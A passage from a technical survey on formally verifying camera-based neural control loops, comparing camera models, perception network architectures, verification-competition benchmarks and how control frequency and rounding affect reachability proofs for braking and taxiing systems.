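where $I$ is the real picture, $\hat I$ the decoder's version, $H$ and $W$ the image's height and width, and $C$ the controller.

The weights $w_{ij}$ increase the penalty for errors in the parts of the picture that matter for control. At first, Geng and colleagues gave dark pixels more weight, because the pole, car or track is darker than the background in their scenes. A later version weights each pixel by its saliency, or relevance to the controller's decision. The second term compares the two actions directly. If a pole 40 pixels tall appears one pixel too far to the left, only about 80 of the 9,216 pixels are wrong and the average pixel error barely changes, but the controller may push the cart in the other direction.

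This decoder's squared pixel error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than that of a GAN with latents, and its error in the controller's action was 1.6 to 16.9 times lower. The tests covered four systems: the cart with the pole, a swinging pendulum, a car climbing out of a valley and a braking car. With the same starting boxes and verifier, the computed range of safety margins was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with the GAN, and the sets of reachable states over the whole run were 2 to 637 times smaller.

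Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from replacing the GAN rather than from the term that compares actions. In an earlier experiment, Geng and colleagues ran the real and the modelled loop from the same random starting states and recorded the largest gap between the two loops' states in each run. For the cart with the pole, the limit that this gap stays within on a new run with 95% probability was 1.472 with the GAN, 0.111 with the decoder trained on pixels alone, and 0.093 with the decoder trained on both terms. The pattern was the same for the pendulum, with limits of 0.358, 0.054 and 0.049.

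The large factors also depend on what the GAN had to represent. Three of the four systems come from Gym, where the state fully determines the image, so the GAN's latents could only add variation that the real images lack. How much they widened the bounds depends on the range the verifier allowed them, which in the first version was the ±0.8 of the taxiing study. The comparison is good evidence that unnecessary latents widen the bounds considerably, but it can't show how well a decoder with one image per state would do on a road where the light changes.

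Suppose a pixel has the value 0.9 in sunshine and 0.3 in shade, and each occurs half the time. The decoder learns the value 0.6, because that single value gives the smallest average squared error. The proof then covers a road at this intermediate brightness, but neither of the two images the camera actually takes. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may struggle with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

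### Latents that stand for physical conditions

Akinwande and colleagues kept the latents but decided in advance what each would represent. The colour version of the braking benchmark has one latent, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0° to 90°. They drove a simulated car towards the obstacle 240 times in one CARLA town, with a new sun altitude each time, and saved 13,056 frames along with the state and the altitude. They then used ordinary regression to train a model to reproduce each frame from the state and the sun's altitude, which takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. They call the result a stochastic world model.

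The design separates the geometry of the picture from its appearance. The state alone determines a stack of 4×4 grids, and three stages enlarge them to 32×32, the size of the final image. Only then does the latent $z$ have any effect. It rescales and shifts each grid $h$ as a whole,

$$\big(1+\gamma(z)\big)\,h+\beta(z)$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear functions of $z$ plus a constant. The same operation acts once more on the colour channels of the image. Since every point in a grid gets the same treatment, the sun can make the sky brighter relative to the road, but it can't move the obstacle. It also can't freely lengthen a shadow. For a fixed state, the last stage has eight grids, and a change in the sun can only mix them in different proportions.

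Akinwande and colleagues chose the layers to suit the verifier. Batch normalisation keeps the values inside a network in a convenient range. After training, it only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, so it has exact linear bounds. Other kinds of normalisation divide by a quantity that depends on the current input, and tools bound that division loosely. The one unusual step is the product of $\gamma(z)$ and $h$. The standard bounds on this product, known as the McCormick relaxation, are planes above and below it. If both factors lie between 0 and 1, the product at the midpoint is 0.25, while the bounds there are 0 and 0.5. Halving both ranges reduces the largest gap to a quarter of its size, so the bounds tighten quickly when the verifier splits a cell.

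Akinwande and colleagues compared camera models by having each one reproduce frames they had kept out of their own model's training. The table gives the root-mean-square error per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

| Benchmark | Camera model | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
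|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN before distillation | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Stochastic world model, smallest | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | Stochastic world model, largest | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grayscale | Stochastic world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
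| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | Stochastic world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

Verification with the larger colour GAN needed more memory than an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, has. The verifier reached a verdict on more than 80% of the cells when it used the smaller model and a simpler perception network than the benchmark's own.

The difference in fidelity is harder to interpret, especially for the colour images. The world model received the sun altitude of each frame it had to reproduce, while the GAN's latents stayed in the middle of their range, so only the world model had information about the lighting. On the grayscale images, where neither model received the lighting, the world model's advantage in pixel error falls from 38% to 10%. Its advantage in structural similarity remains large, but it was trained partly to optimise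 this score. Cai and colleagues haven't published the training pictures for their GANs. If those showed another road or came from a different camera position, the GANs would score badly here for reasons unrelated to their design.

Taxiing gives the cleanest comparison, because all the models learned from the same 10,000 images. A world model of almost the same size as the distilled GAN had an error about a fifth lower, even though the GAN had trained on the test frames. So regression seems to reproduce a typical image better than a GAN does. Katz and colleagues instead measured whether their model can produce each real image for some value of its latents. This is closer to what a proof needs, but Akinwande and colleagues didn't report it for their model.

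### The dispute over latent variables

Geng et al. and Akinwande et al. both point out that a GAN's latents have no physical meaning, so nobody can say what their correct range is. For example, the taxiing proof lets each latent vary by ±0.8, while the grayscale braking GAN has four latents that vary by ±0.01. A reader cannot tell which weather or which kinds of car either range includes.

Geng and colleagues remove the latents, which a GAN uses to produce diverse images. Verification is easier when the set of images is small and tightly bounded, because extra images make the computed sets of states grow faster, until the verifier can no longer prove that a safe controller is safe. To get tighter bounds, Geng and colleagues accept that a model with one image per state may differ more from the real camera.

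Akinwande and colleagues object that removing the latents also removes the variation that makes a camera hard to verify, since a camera can give different pictures of the same situation but the model gives only one picture per state. They think it is better to give each latent a physical meaning, so that its range can be stated in terms a person can check, such as a sun between 0° and 90° above the horizon.

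Suppose a perception network overestimates the distance to an obstacle by 2 m when the sun is low and underestimates it by 2 m when the sun is high. A camera model with one image per state shows average light, in which the estimate may be about right. The verifier could then certify that the car stops 1 m short of the obstacle, even though it would hit the obstacle at sunset. If the model included the sun's height as a latent variable, verification would reveal the problem. However, cells with small safety margins would become harder to prove safe, because the verifier would have to consider a wider range of actions at every step.

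The latent version also covers some image sequences that can't occur. In the training data, the sun's altitude is fixed during each drive, but the proof allows any altitude at every step, so the sun can jump from the horizon to overhead within 0.05 seconds. The method remains sound but is more pessimistic than necessary. For braking, the added pessimism may be small, since a sun altitude that is bad in one frame could well be bad in every frame. An aircraft or a balanced pole might be more sensitive to errors that change sign from step to step.

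Making the sun's altitude a state variable that stays constant during a run would rule out the jumps. Brake strength is such a variable in the four-variable braking car of Geng and colleagues. The proof would then cover every constant altitude, but the starting set would gain a dimension. Dividing the altitude into just ten ranges would turn the 10,000 cells of the braking grid into 100,000.

One can also leave out the variation and add a margin for it afterwards. Geng and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their work by enlarging the final set of states by the measured gap between the real and the modelled runs. The guarantee then applies to the real system, or at least to the simulator's own pictures, but it holds with 95% probability instead of certainty. For the car in the valley, the margin lowered the share of successful cells that the method could prove only from 96% to 94%.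 For the pendulum the share fell from 93% to 65%, and for the cart with the pole from 85% to 13%, because small errors grow quickly in an unstable system. *Action-Guided Reachability* drops this step and leaves it to future work, so its certificates apply only to the modelled loop.

Neither group has tried both kinds of model on the same road scene with the same verifier. Repeating the proof with the sun fixed at one altitude in the model of Akinwande and colleagues would show directly how many cells the latent adds. Even with the latent, the model covers a narrow range of conditions. All the frames come from a simulator and show one town with no rain, dirt on the lens or other traffic, and only the sun's altitude varies. Each further condition needs its own latent and training pictures, and it widens the set of images again.

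The most complete braking proof so far, the one with a verdict for every grid cell, uses the grayscale GAN, which has the lowest structural similarity in the table. Its four latents vary by only ±0.01. If that GAN trained on latents between −1 and 1, as the taxiing generator did, the proof covers one hundred-millionth of the latent volume. Volume is a crude measure because most of it might correspond to nearly identical pictures, but the published work gives no better one for this model.

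## Size and type of the perception network

The camera model determines which images a proof has to cover, but how tightly a verifier can bound the resulting commands depends largely on the perception network. The network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to bound those commands tightly.

### Undecided units

Parameters are the weights and constants that training fixes. Linear bounds lose no precision when they pass through additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so parameters take memory and time but do not loosen the bounds by themselves. The nonlinear units loosen them, and a network can have many of these units with few parameters. A convolutional layer, for example, applies the same small set of weights at every point of the image.

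The convolutional perception network of the grayscale braking benchmark has about 98,000 parameters and 7,680 ReLU units, based on the layer sizes that Cai and colleagues published. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of fully connected networks with 1,750 ReLU units each and between 575,000 and 1.1 million parameters. These networks have roughly 6 to 11 times as many parameters as the braking network but less than a quarter as many ReLU units.

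Many of the units may cause no trouble at all. Suppose the verifier knows that the input $x$ of a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l$ is at least 0, the unit passes $x$ on unchanged, and if $u$ is at most 0, the output is 0. In both cases the unit is linear over the whole range and the bounds are exact. Only a unit whose range includes both signs is undecided, and then

$$0 \;\le\; \max(0,x) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l} \qquad (l<0<u)$$

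The upper limit is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. With $l=-1$ and $u=1$, this line has the value one half at $x=0$, while the true output is 0. Halving the range halves this gap and also turns some undecided units into decided ones, which is a large part of why smaller cells help.

A verifier can also split an undecided unit into two cases, positive input and negative input, and the unit is exactly linear in each. Twenty undecided units then give up to $2^{20}$ cases, about a million, although many of them can't occur. Cai and colleagues used such an exact method on the taxiing network, which consists only of ReLU units and linear layers. They judged it infeasible for the braking networks because of their size and their other nonlinear functions. For example, the braking camera model ends in a tanh, which is curved, so no finite number of cases makes it linear.

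The number of undecided units depends on the set of inputs as well as on the network. A classic test in the competition uses 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 units. When their developers first checked ten properties, run times ranged from seconds to days and some runs never finished, although the networks were all the same size.

Two other test sets in the competition show even more directly that a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more undecided units. This makes the same property harder to prove, and the rewritten versions get three times the time limit. SAT ReLU encodes logic puzzles with up to 100 variables in networks that have one hidden layer and at most 35,000 parameters. No known method solves such puzzles quickly in every case, so some very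 small networks may stay hard to verify with any tool.

Depth matters because any excess width in the ranges computed for one layer carries into the next. If, for illustration, every layer made the ranges 10% too wide, they would be about twice as wide as they should be after 8 layers and about eight times as wide after 22. The two braking systems of Cai and colleagues have 8 and 22 convolutional layers, counting the camera model, and the deeper one also has two attention layers.

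### Why attention is hard to bound

An attention layer combines information from all over the image at every point. For point $i$, it computes

$$y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m}}$$

where $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are short lists of numbers that the layer computes from the image features at points $i$ and $j$. The score $q_i\cdot k_j$ measures how relevant point $j$ is to point $i$. The exponentials and the division turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

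A plain ReLU network multiplies uncertain quantities only by fixed weights. In an attention layer, $q$, $k$ and $v$ all depend on the image, so the layer multiplies one uncertain quantity by another, first in the scores and again in $w_{ij}v_j$. Even the tightest linear bounds on such a product leave a gap, as in the camera model with the sun latent. The exponential then magnifies the slack in the score bounds. If a score is uncertain by 1 in either direction, the largest possible value of its exponential is 7.4 times the smallest.

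The division adds a further difficulty because the weights depend on each other. For an image with two points and $v_1=v_2=1$, the output is exactly 1, since the weights add up to 1. But if the difference between the two scores lies between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and bounding the weights separately gives an output between 0.54 and 1.46. Linear bounds recover most of this loss in such a small example, but with hundreds of points the denominator is a sum of hundreds of exponentials, each with its own slack.

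The perception network in the colour braking benchmark has an attention layer that works on a 16×16 grid of points. If the layer compares each point with all 256, it produces 65,536 weights, over eight times the number of ReLU units in the convolutional network.

The library behind the verification tool alpha-beta-CROWN supports attention, but Akinwande and colleagues describe efficient bounds for it as an open problem. When the alpha-beta-CROWN team contributed a test set of image transformers (networks built mainly from attention layers) to the competition, the team limited them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. It also replaced their usual normalisation with batch normalisation, which is easier to bound.

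### Three perception networks with equal computing time

Akinwande and colleagues tested how much the choice of perception network matters in a closed-loop system. They trained three networks on the same simulator frames, combined each with their colour camera model, and gave the verifier about ten GPU-hours per network. The starting states were a block of 100 cells covering distances from 10.8 to 16.8 m and speeds from 8.7 to 11.7 m/s. Full braking can stop a car within about 9 m from any of these states.

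| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | GPU time per verified cell | Mean distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 min | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 11 min | 0.383 m |
| Attention, size of the released network | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 min | 0.166 m |

The networks in the first two rows differ only slightly in size and accuracy, so comparing them isolates the effect of network type fairly well. Attention roughly doubled the time per cell. From the second row to the third, the parameter count rose about 15-fold and the number of verified cells fell by a factor of 5.5.

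The true gaps may be larger. The verifier began with the cells that had the most clearance, so the ten cells verified with the largest network were probably among the easiest, whereas with the convolutional network it processed the whole block and continued elsewhere. However, the test covered only one small part of the state space and one trained network of each kind, and up to three calculations shared a graphics processor at a time. The average times per cell are therefore rough.

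The network that was hardest to verify was also the most accurate, with less than half the distance error of the others. For this benchmark, the loss of accuracy from choosing a simpler network looks tolerable, because a mean error of 0.38 m is smaller than the 0.6 m width of a cell. The mean does not bound the error on the worst image, though, and on harder scenes a network of 98,000 parameters might not be good enough to control the car. A developer would then have to choose between a network that drives better and one that is practical to verify.

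### A camera model too large for the memory

The colour benchmark's original image generator, the GAN that needed more memory than an H100 has, also contains an attention layer. Akinwande and colleagues don't break down the memory use, but the layer sizes may explain it.

Near its output, the generator has layers of 256 grids with 32×32 points, or 262,144 values per layer. Linear bounds relate values in one layer to values in an earlier one, and a complete table of coefficients between two layers of this size would have about 69 billion entries. At four bytes each, the entries would take 275 GB, while an H100 typically has 80 GB of memory. The largest layer in the smaller camera model of Akinwande and colleagues has 8,192 values, and a complete table between two layers of that size would take 0.27 GB. Tools avoid storing complete tables where they can, so these figures only show how fast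 the demand for memory grows with layer width, with a layer 32 times as wide needing a table about a thousand times as large.

Akinwande and colleagues write that they know of no procedure that can handle the original generator, but Cai and colleagues reported results for it, together with the attention-based perception network, for a car that updates its braking 10 times per second instead of 20. They verified 5,707 cells and left 7.8% unresolved. With their convolutional version at the same rate, they verified 5,739 cells and left 7.4% unresolved. The attention version did almost as well but took roughly ten times as long.

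The two accounts are compatible if the memory needed depends on settings such as how the tool stores its coefficients or how many boxes it processes at once. Neither publication gives enough detail to tell whether it does. The 10 Hz result at least makes it unlikely that attention rules out a closed-loop proof in principle. With the latents confined to ±0.01 and enough machine time, the bounds were tight enough for most of the grid.

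### Four ways to bound the same loop

A verifier can also use computing time to tighten the bounds for each cell instead of checking more cells. Geng and colleagues measured this trade-off with four bounding methods on the same camera models and controllers. Based on the published layer sizes, each pair of networks had about 68,000 parameters and 40,000 nonlinear units. Most of these units were in or near the 96×96 image.

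Plain intervals need one pass from input to output. The forward-backward method carries linear bounds forward through the layers, then traces the final output back once. The full backward method, CROWN, also traces back every intermediate unit, including those in the large image layers. Star sets describe the possible values as a shape bounded by many linear inequalities, and finding its limits generally requires solving optimisation problems.

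The table gives the width of the computed range of safety margins over 20 steps, averaged over ten starting boxes, and the time per box. The margins have different scales, so the widths can be compared only within a row.

| System | Intervals | Forward-backward linear | Full backward linear | Star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole | 0.695 (0.07 s) | 0.013 (0.81 s) | 0.010 (53 s) | 0.010 (894 s) |
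| Car in valley | 0.315 (0.08 s) | 0.171 (1.1 s) | 0.143 (71 s) | 0.161 (767 s) |
| Pendulum | 1.533 (0.10 s) | 0.847 (1.1 s) | 0.545 (74 s) | 0.571 (373 s) |
| Braking car | 1.960 (0.13 s) | 0.624 (1.9 s) | 0.231 (98 s) | 0.205 (149 s) |

For the cart-pole, nearly all of the narrowing happens in the first second of computation. Star sets took about 1,100 times as long as the forward-backward method and reduced the width of the range only from 0.013 to 0.010. For the braking car, however, the slower methods cut the width by about two thirds.

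A faster method leaves time to split the boxes further, but the extra splitting can't always make up for loose bounds. With a 400-second limit for the pendulum, the interval method processed 68,437 boxes and proved nothing about any of them. The forward-backward method processed 7,456 boxes and left 23% of the starting set unresolved.

The toy controller from the beginning shows how this can happen. With $n$ cells, its computed intervals start small but double at every later step, whatever $n$ is. Keeping the result within ±1 after 20 steps takes about half a million cells, although the true state has been 0 since the first step.

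For the braking car, the forward-backward method's better bounds hardly helped until Geng and colleagues chose more cleverly how to split the four-variable starting set. When the verifier halved every dimension, the method left 87% of the set unresolved, compared with 89% for intervals.

The larger runs all used the forward-backward method because each run needs thousands of calculations. That choice is easy to defend under the study's limits, since 800 seconds would allow about eight full backward calculations for the braking car. It may not be the best choice for a proof that can use hundreds of GPU-hours. On this system, the forward-backward method can process 53 boxes in the time one full backward calculation takes, but nobody has tested which method resolves more of the starting set in the same time.

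### Networks verified outside a loop

Research on verifying a single pass through a network, without feedback, covers much larger networks. VNN-COMP, the competition that Kaulen and colleagues report on, has compared tools for this task every year since 2020. Sasaki and colleagues report on the 2026 neural-network category of ARCH-COMP, a contest for closed loops. They describe the two contests as complementary because one covers single passes and the other covers closed loops. The networks in the closed-loop contest are far smaller. Cai and colleagues note that in 2023 they generally had a few dozen units and at most six layers, and took no images as input.

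The largest network in VNN-COMP 2025 was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. The questions about it ranged from changing one pixel to changing every pixel slightly. When only one pixel changes, most values in each early layer are known and fixed, so the verifier has to bound only a small part of those layers. VGG16 was in the competition's extended track, which was for test sets that fewer than half of the teams had voted to include in the main track.

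The main track included classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and around 20 layers, nearly the design of ResNet18, and tools had 100 seconds for each image on these. The tools were tested on networks of all these sizes, but a tool may have failed on many of the questions. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

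Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on combining linear bound propagation on graphics processors with splitting into cases. The braking proofs use the same methods, so the difference in network size comes from the questions being asked, not from better tools outside the loop.

The most obvious difference is the range of images. The image transformers in the competition had to keep their answer when each pixel changed by at most 1/255 of the brightness scale, which is too little for a person to notice. Another test set, MetaRoom, is closer to what a moving robot sees, because its images change with the position of the camera. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera moves only by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. One cell of the braking grid is 60 cm wide, about 30,000 times that range. This comparison somewhat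 understates the difficulty of MetaRoom, which lets each pixel vary independently within its limits, while a camera model keeps the pixels linked and so makes wider ranges manageable.

Verifying a classifier also requires a different kind of result from verifying a control loop. A classifier passes if the correct class keeps the highest score for every image in the set. The bounds can be very loose as long as they prove this, and their slack has no further effect. In a loop, the verifier needs numerical limits on the distance or the steering angle, and all the slack in those limits carries over into the next set of states, which the same network then has to process.

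A loop also requires many more calculations. If each of the about 6,500 safe cells in the braking grid takes 50 steps, the loop requires 325,000 passes through the network before any splitting. If each pass took 100 seconds, the time the competition allows for one image, all of them would take more than a year on one machine.

Competition questions are also selected. For the image transformers, the alpha-beta-CROWN team left out images that a basic method could already prove and images for which a search had found a counterexample. Both networks were trained on deliberately disturbed images, which usually makes a network easier to verify, and they classified only about 60% of normal test images correctly. A team that fails on one image loses only the points for that image, but if the verifier of a control loop can't bound one step tightly enough, the whole run from a given cell may stay unresolved.

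The closest match to a camera-driven control loop is a test set contributed by Cai, Bak and a colleague. It joins an image generator for the braking scene to a network that estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier must show that the estimate stays close to the distance used to generate the image. The networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, some include transformers, and the images are up to 64×64 pixels. Only five inputs vary, the distance and four latent variables, each within a small range. Size alone therefore doesn't exclude such networks from verification problems of this form. But each problem covers only one image and specifies the allowed error in the estimate, whereas in a control loop that error changes where the car takes its next picture.

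## Time horizon and the error that builds up between steps

The time horizon determines how many times in a row a verifier has to bound the networks' outputs, and each calculation starts with the slack left in the previous bounds.

### Three ways to count a horizon

The table gives the horizons of the main studies in all three units.

| System | Study | Motion steps | Seconds | Control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
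| Taxiing | Akinwande and colleagues | 320 | 16 | about 16 |
| Braking, standard | Akinwande and colleagues | 238 | 11.9 | 238 |
| Braking, four variables | Geng and colleagues | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | Geng and colleagues | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Cart with pole | Geng and colleagues | 20 | 0.4 | 20 |

Akinwande and colleagues define the first two windows, although they ran their proof only on braking.

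Someone who wants to use the system cares most about the time horizon in seconds. Balancing the pole for ten seconds would take 500 control actions, 25 times as many as the proof covers. The number of control actions matters more for the verifier, because each one brings a new image, another pass through both networks and a new enclosure of the result. The distance the system moves between actions also matters, and in the braking benchmark it almost entirely determined the outcome.

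### Proofs without a time limit

After every step, Katz and colleagues rounded the computed reachable set outwards to include the whole of every grid cell it touched, then started the next step from all those cells. This makes the set larger, but allows a proof with no time limit.

Suppose a controller halves a vehicle's distance from a line at every step, and the verifier rounds each range outward to whole cells 1 m wide. A starting range of 0 to 8 m shrinks to 0 to 4 m, then 0 to 2 m, then 0 to 1 m. The next true range is 0 to 0.5 m, which rounds out to 0 to 1 m again. Each computed set depends only on the one before it, so once a set repeats its predecessor, all later sets are the same. The verifier has then found an invariant set, which the vehicle can't leave once inside.

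In the taxiing proof this happened after 16 seconds. Cai and colleagues repeated the calculation and got 22 seconds, so the exact time depends on details of the implementation. The conclusion "for all later time" also depends on the runway continuing to look as it does in the training pictures, which show a 200-metre stretch. An aircraft at 5 m/s crosses that in 40 seconds.

The verifier can also work backward on the same grid. It marks every unsafe cell, then every cell that can reach a marked cell, and repeats until it finds no more. The grid is finite, so this process must end, and any cell still unmarked is safe for unlimited time. Cai and colleagues used this method for the braking benchmark. It also saves computation, because the verifier bounds the networks once per cell and can reuse the result at every later step.

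### Two kinds of excess

Cai and colleagues used the method of Katz and colleagues as their baseline and traced its looseness to one-step and multi-step error. Part of the one-step error comes from losing the link between heading and steering angle, and the rest comes from enclosing a set with curved edges in a box. The multi-step error comes from rounding this box out to whole cells, which then serve as the next starting set. Each error increases the other, because a larger starting set produces a wider range of images and commands.

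To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues bound the next state directly, without first bounding the command. They call this composition and give two versions. The simpler version adds the equations of motion to the network as a last layer, so bounds propagate from the old state to the new one in a single pass.

The simple version failed on the taxiing system, whose motion depends on the tangent of the steering angle. The tangent grows without limit as the angle approaches 90°. The tool's first rough bounds on the angle went past 90°, so the computed heading became infinite.

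The other version uses the exact method for ReLU networks, which returns star sets that record which states lead to which commands. It then replaces the nonlinear equations of motion with a linear approximation around the middle of the set, and adds an interval wide enough to cover the approximation error. Starting from one cell, the baseline reached 18 cells after one control period and composition reached 13.

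### Joining several periods

With composition, the verifier still rounds after every period. Cai and colleagues therefore round less often by unrolling the loop. They place several copies of the loop one after another, each with its own camera model, controller and equations of motion, and treat the chain as one large network. The verifier computes the states after the last copy in a single calculation and rounds only then. It also has to compute the states after each earlier copy, or it could miss a collision in between.

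Every copy needs its own latent variables, because the scenery can change from one image to the next. Two joined taxiing periods have six inputs instead of four, and three joined braking periods have 14. The network also becomes two or three times as deep.

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025), an earlier paper by Akinwande, Sidrane and others, calls the step-by-step approach concrete and the joined approach symbolic, and names scalability as the main difficulty with the symbolic approach. Working backwards from the unsafe region involves the same choice. According to *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), a step-by-step calculation adds error because each step starts from an over-approximation. Using constraints from several steps at once tightens the result but makes each optimisation problem harder.

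From the same taxiing cell, the baseline gave 55 reachable cells after two periods, composition alone gave 40, and joining two periods gave 25. For the usual starting set, which covers the full width of the runway and headings within 10°, the invariant sets contained 661, 383 and 240 of the 16,384 cells, respectively. Composition removed about 42% of the baseline's cells, and joining two periods removed 37% of those left.

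On the standard taxiing problem, all three methods showed that the aircraft settles near the centreline, so this improvement didn't change the main conclusion. It did matter when Cai and colleagues made the problem harder. With cells twice as wide in both directions and starting positions within 9 m of the centreline, the proof failed after 3 seconds for the baseline and for composition alone, but held with two joined periods. With a less-trained controller and a starting set on one side of the runway, the baseline failed after 15 seconds and both newer methods succeeded.

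### A nearly stopped car that reaches the obstacle

In the braking benchmark, a car moves much less between control actions than the taxiing aircraft does. For example, the cell with the greatest distances from the obstacle and the lowest speeds covers 59.4 to 60 m and 0 to 0.3 m/s. A car in this cell moves at most 1.5 cm in one control period of 0.05 seconds. It also slows by at least 0.127 m/s per period even without braking, so in the model it stops within three steps, after moving less than 3 cm.

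The computed set, by contrast, touches the obstacle after 99 steps, or about five seconds. After one step, the smallest possible distance is 59.385 m, which is 1.5 cm into the neighbouring cell. Rounding adds that whole cell, so the next step starts from distances down to 58.8 m. The largest possible speed has fallen to about 0.17 m/s, but rounding raises it back to 0.3 m/s, the top of the lowest speed cell. Each later step therefore crosses another border by 1.5 cm and adds another 60 cm.

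Cai and colleagues could not prove any of the grid's 10,000 cells safe when they analyzed one period at a time, even with composition included. They used the simple version for the braking networks, where it works because the equations of motion are linear.

Joining two periods is enough for the cell in the example. Even without braking, the car slows by at least 0.25 m/s in 0.1 seconds, so very light braking stops it before the first rounding. Over three periods, it stops without any braking. Across the grid, joining two periods verified 384 cells and joining three verified 2,669. Simulations showed that another 3,463 cells were unsafe, leaving 38.7% of the grid unresolved. Cai and colleagues stopped at three periods because the analysis time kept increasing.

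### Why slower control is easier to verify

Cai and colleagues then lowered the control frequency from 20 Hz to 10 Hz and 5 Hz, so that the car moves farther between roundings. The driving got slightly worse, with 1.7% and 4.4% more unsafe cells in simulation. But with three joined periods, the share of unresolved cells fell from 38.7% to 7.4% at 10 Hz and 3.5% at 5 Hz.

The table arranges their counts of verified cells by the time between roundings, which is the control period times the number of joined periods.

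| Time between roundings | 20 Hz | 10 Hz | 5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0 | – | – |
| 0.10 s | 384 | 390 | – |
| 0.15 s | 2,669 | – | – |
| 0.20 s | – | 2,892 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | – | 5,739 | – |
| 0.40 s | – | – | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | – | – | 6,035 |

The counts are almost the same wherever two frequencies share a row. One period at 10 Hz works as well as two joined periods at 20 Hz, although the joined network is twice as deep. At 10 Hz, the attention-based version stayed within 32 cells of the convolutional one, whether one, two or three periods were joined. So the time between roundings explains nearly all the variation, and the depth and architecture of the networks seem to have made little difference.

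The paper's appendix labels the frequencies in the opposite order from its main text, with 5 Hz for the series 0, 384 and 2,669. The main text's order is almost certainly right, because the unresolved shares and increases in unsafe cells reported there match the counts only in that order.

A finer grid would also reduce the rounding, but it would have more cells. Slower control adds no computing time, but it changes the system to make verification easier. Verifying an extra 3,366 cells at 5 Hz doesn't show that the car is safer at that control rate.

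### Control in continuous time

The same effect appears in taxiing at higher steering frequencies. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, kept the usual grid and changed only how often the aircraft steers. They could verify 90% of the state space at 1 Hz, 89% at 2 Hz, 76% at 10 Hz and none of it at 100 Hz.

An aircraft pointing 10° away from the centreline moves 87 cm sideways in one second, which is about five cells. In a hundredth of a second it moves 9 mm, or a twentieth of a cell, so rounding has the same effect as it did on the nearly stopped car.

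ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues went to the limit and assumed that the controller updates the steering continuously. No control period then dictates when to round. The difficulty is that tools for continuous motion need equations, and a neural network isn't one they can handle. The method therefore replaces the camera model and controller with a simple formula in each cell:

1. It simulates runs from random points in the cell and draws a region around their start and end points, with some extra room.
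2. It fits a linear function from the state to the steering angle in this region.
3. It adds an uncertainty interval to cover the difference between this function and the network.
4. A standard tool for differential equations computes where the aircraft can go in one time step.
5. If the aircraft could leave the region during the step, the method enlarges the region and starts again.

The results for all cells form a map of which cells lead to which. The forward and backward calculations then work as before. The method verified 84% of the state space, more than the fixed-frequency method did at 10 Hz. The reachable set converged to a small area near the centreline, but with the fixed-frequency method it grew uncontrollably as the frequency rose.

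However, this is not yet a complete proof, because it depends on the uncertainty interval in every cell covering the network's behaviour. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to confirm this with two network verifiers, but got no answer for around 80% of the cells. Most alpha-beta-CROWN calculations timed out even with a 12-hour limit. Most of the cells that got an answer passed, but a few had a counterexample about 5% outside the interval. Widening all the intervals by 10% reduced the verified share only to 83%, but the tools still couldn't check most cells.

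Continuous steering is also an idealisation, because a camera delivers separate images. A proof that assumes continuous steering doesn't automatically cover a controller that holds each command for a twentieth of a second. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that real systems don't run at an exactly fixed frequency either, and they leave variable timing to future work.

### Every cell decided at 20 Hz

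Akinwande and colleagues returned to the grayscale braking system at its original 20 Hz and resolved every cell. They use the grid only to divide up the starting states. The verifier then carries the computed bounds on distance and speed from step to step without rounding them to cells. A cell counts as verified if the smallest possible distance stays above zero until the largest possible speed reaches zero.

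The procedure first searches for crashes, using 5,000 simulated runs per cell and further targeted attempts. It repeats any crash in higher-precision arithmetic before marking the cell as falsified. The remaining cells go through several kinds of analysis. Forward analysis follows the set step by step and adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to tighten them. If this fails, the verifier divides the cell into 4, 16 or 36 pieces, or 144 in three cases. Symbolic analysis joins several steps, as in the work of Cai and colleagues.

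Backward analysis finds the states from which the car could still hit the obstacle. The verifier computes the set of states the car can reach after some number of steps and checks that it contains none of those unsafe states. Suppose a car starts 50 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and full braking has slowed it to 12 m/s with 34 m left. Even if the brakes do nothing from then on, the built-in deceleration of 2.53 m/s² stops it within about 29 m, so the verifier does not need to analyze any later images.

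| Verdict | Grayscale, GAN | Colour, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Verified by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Verified by tighter bounds and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Verified by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
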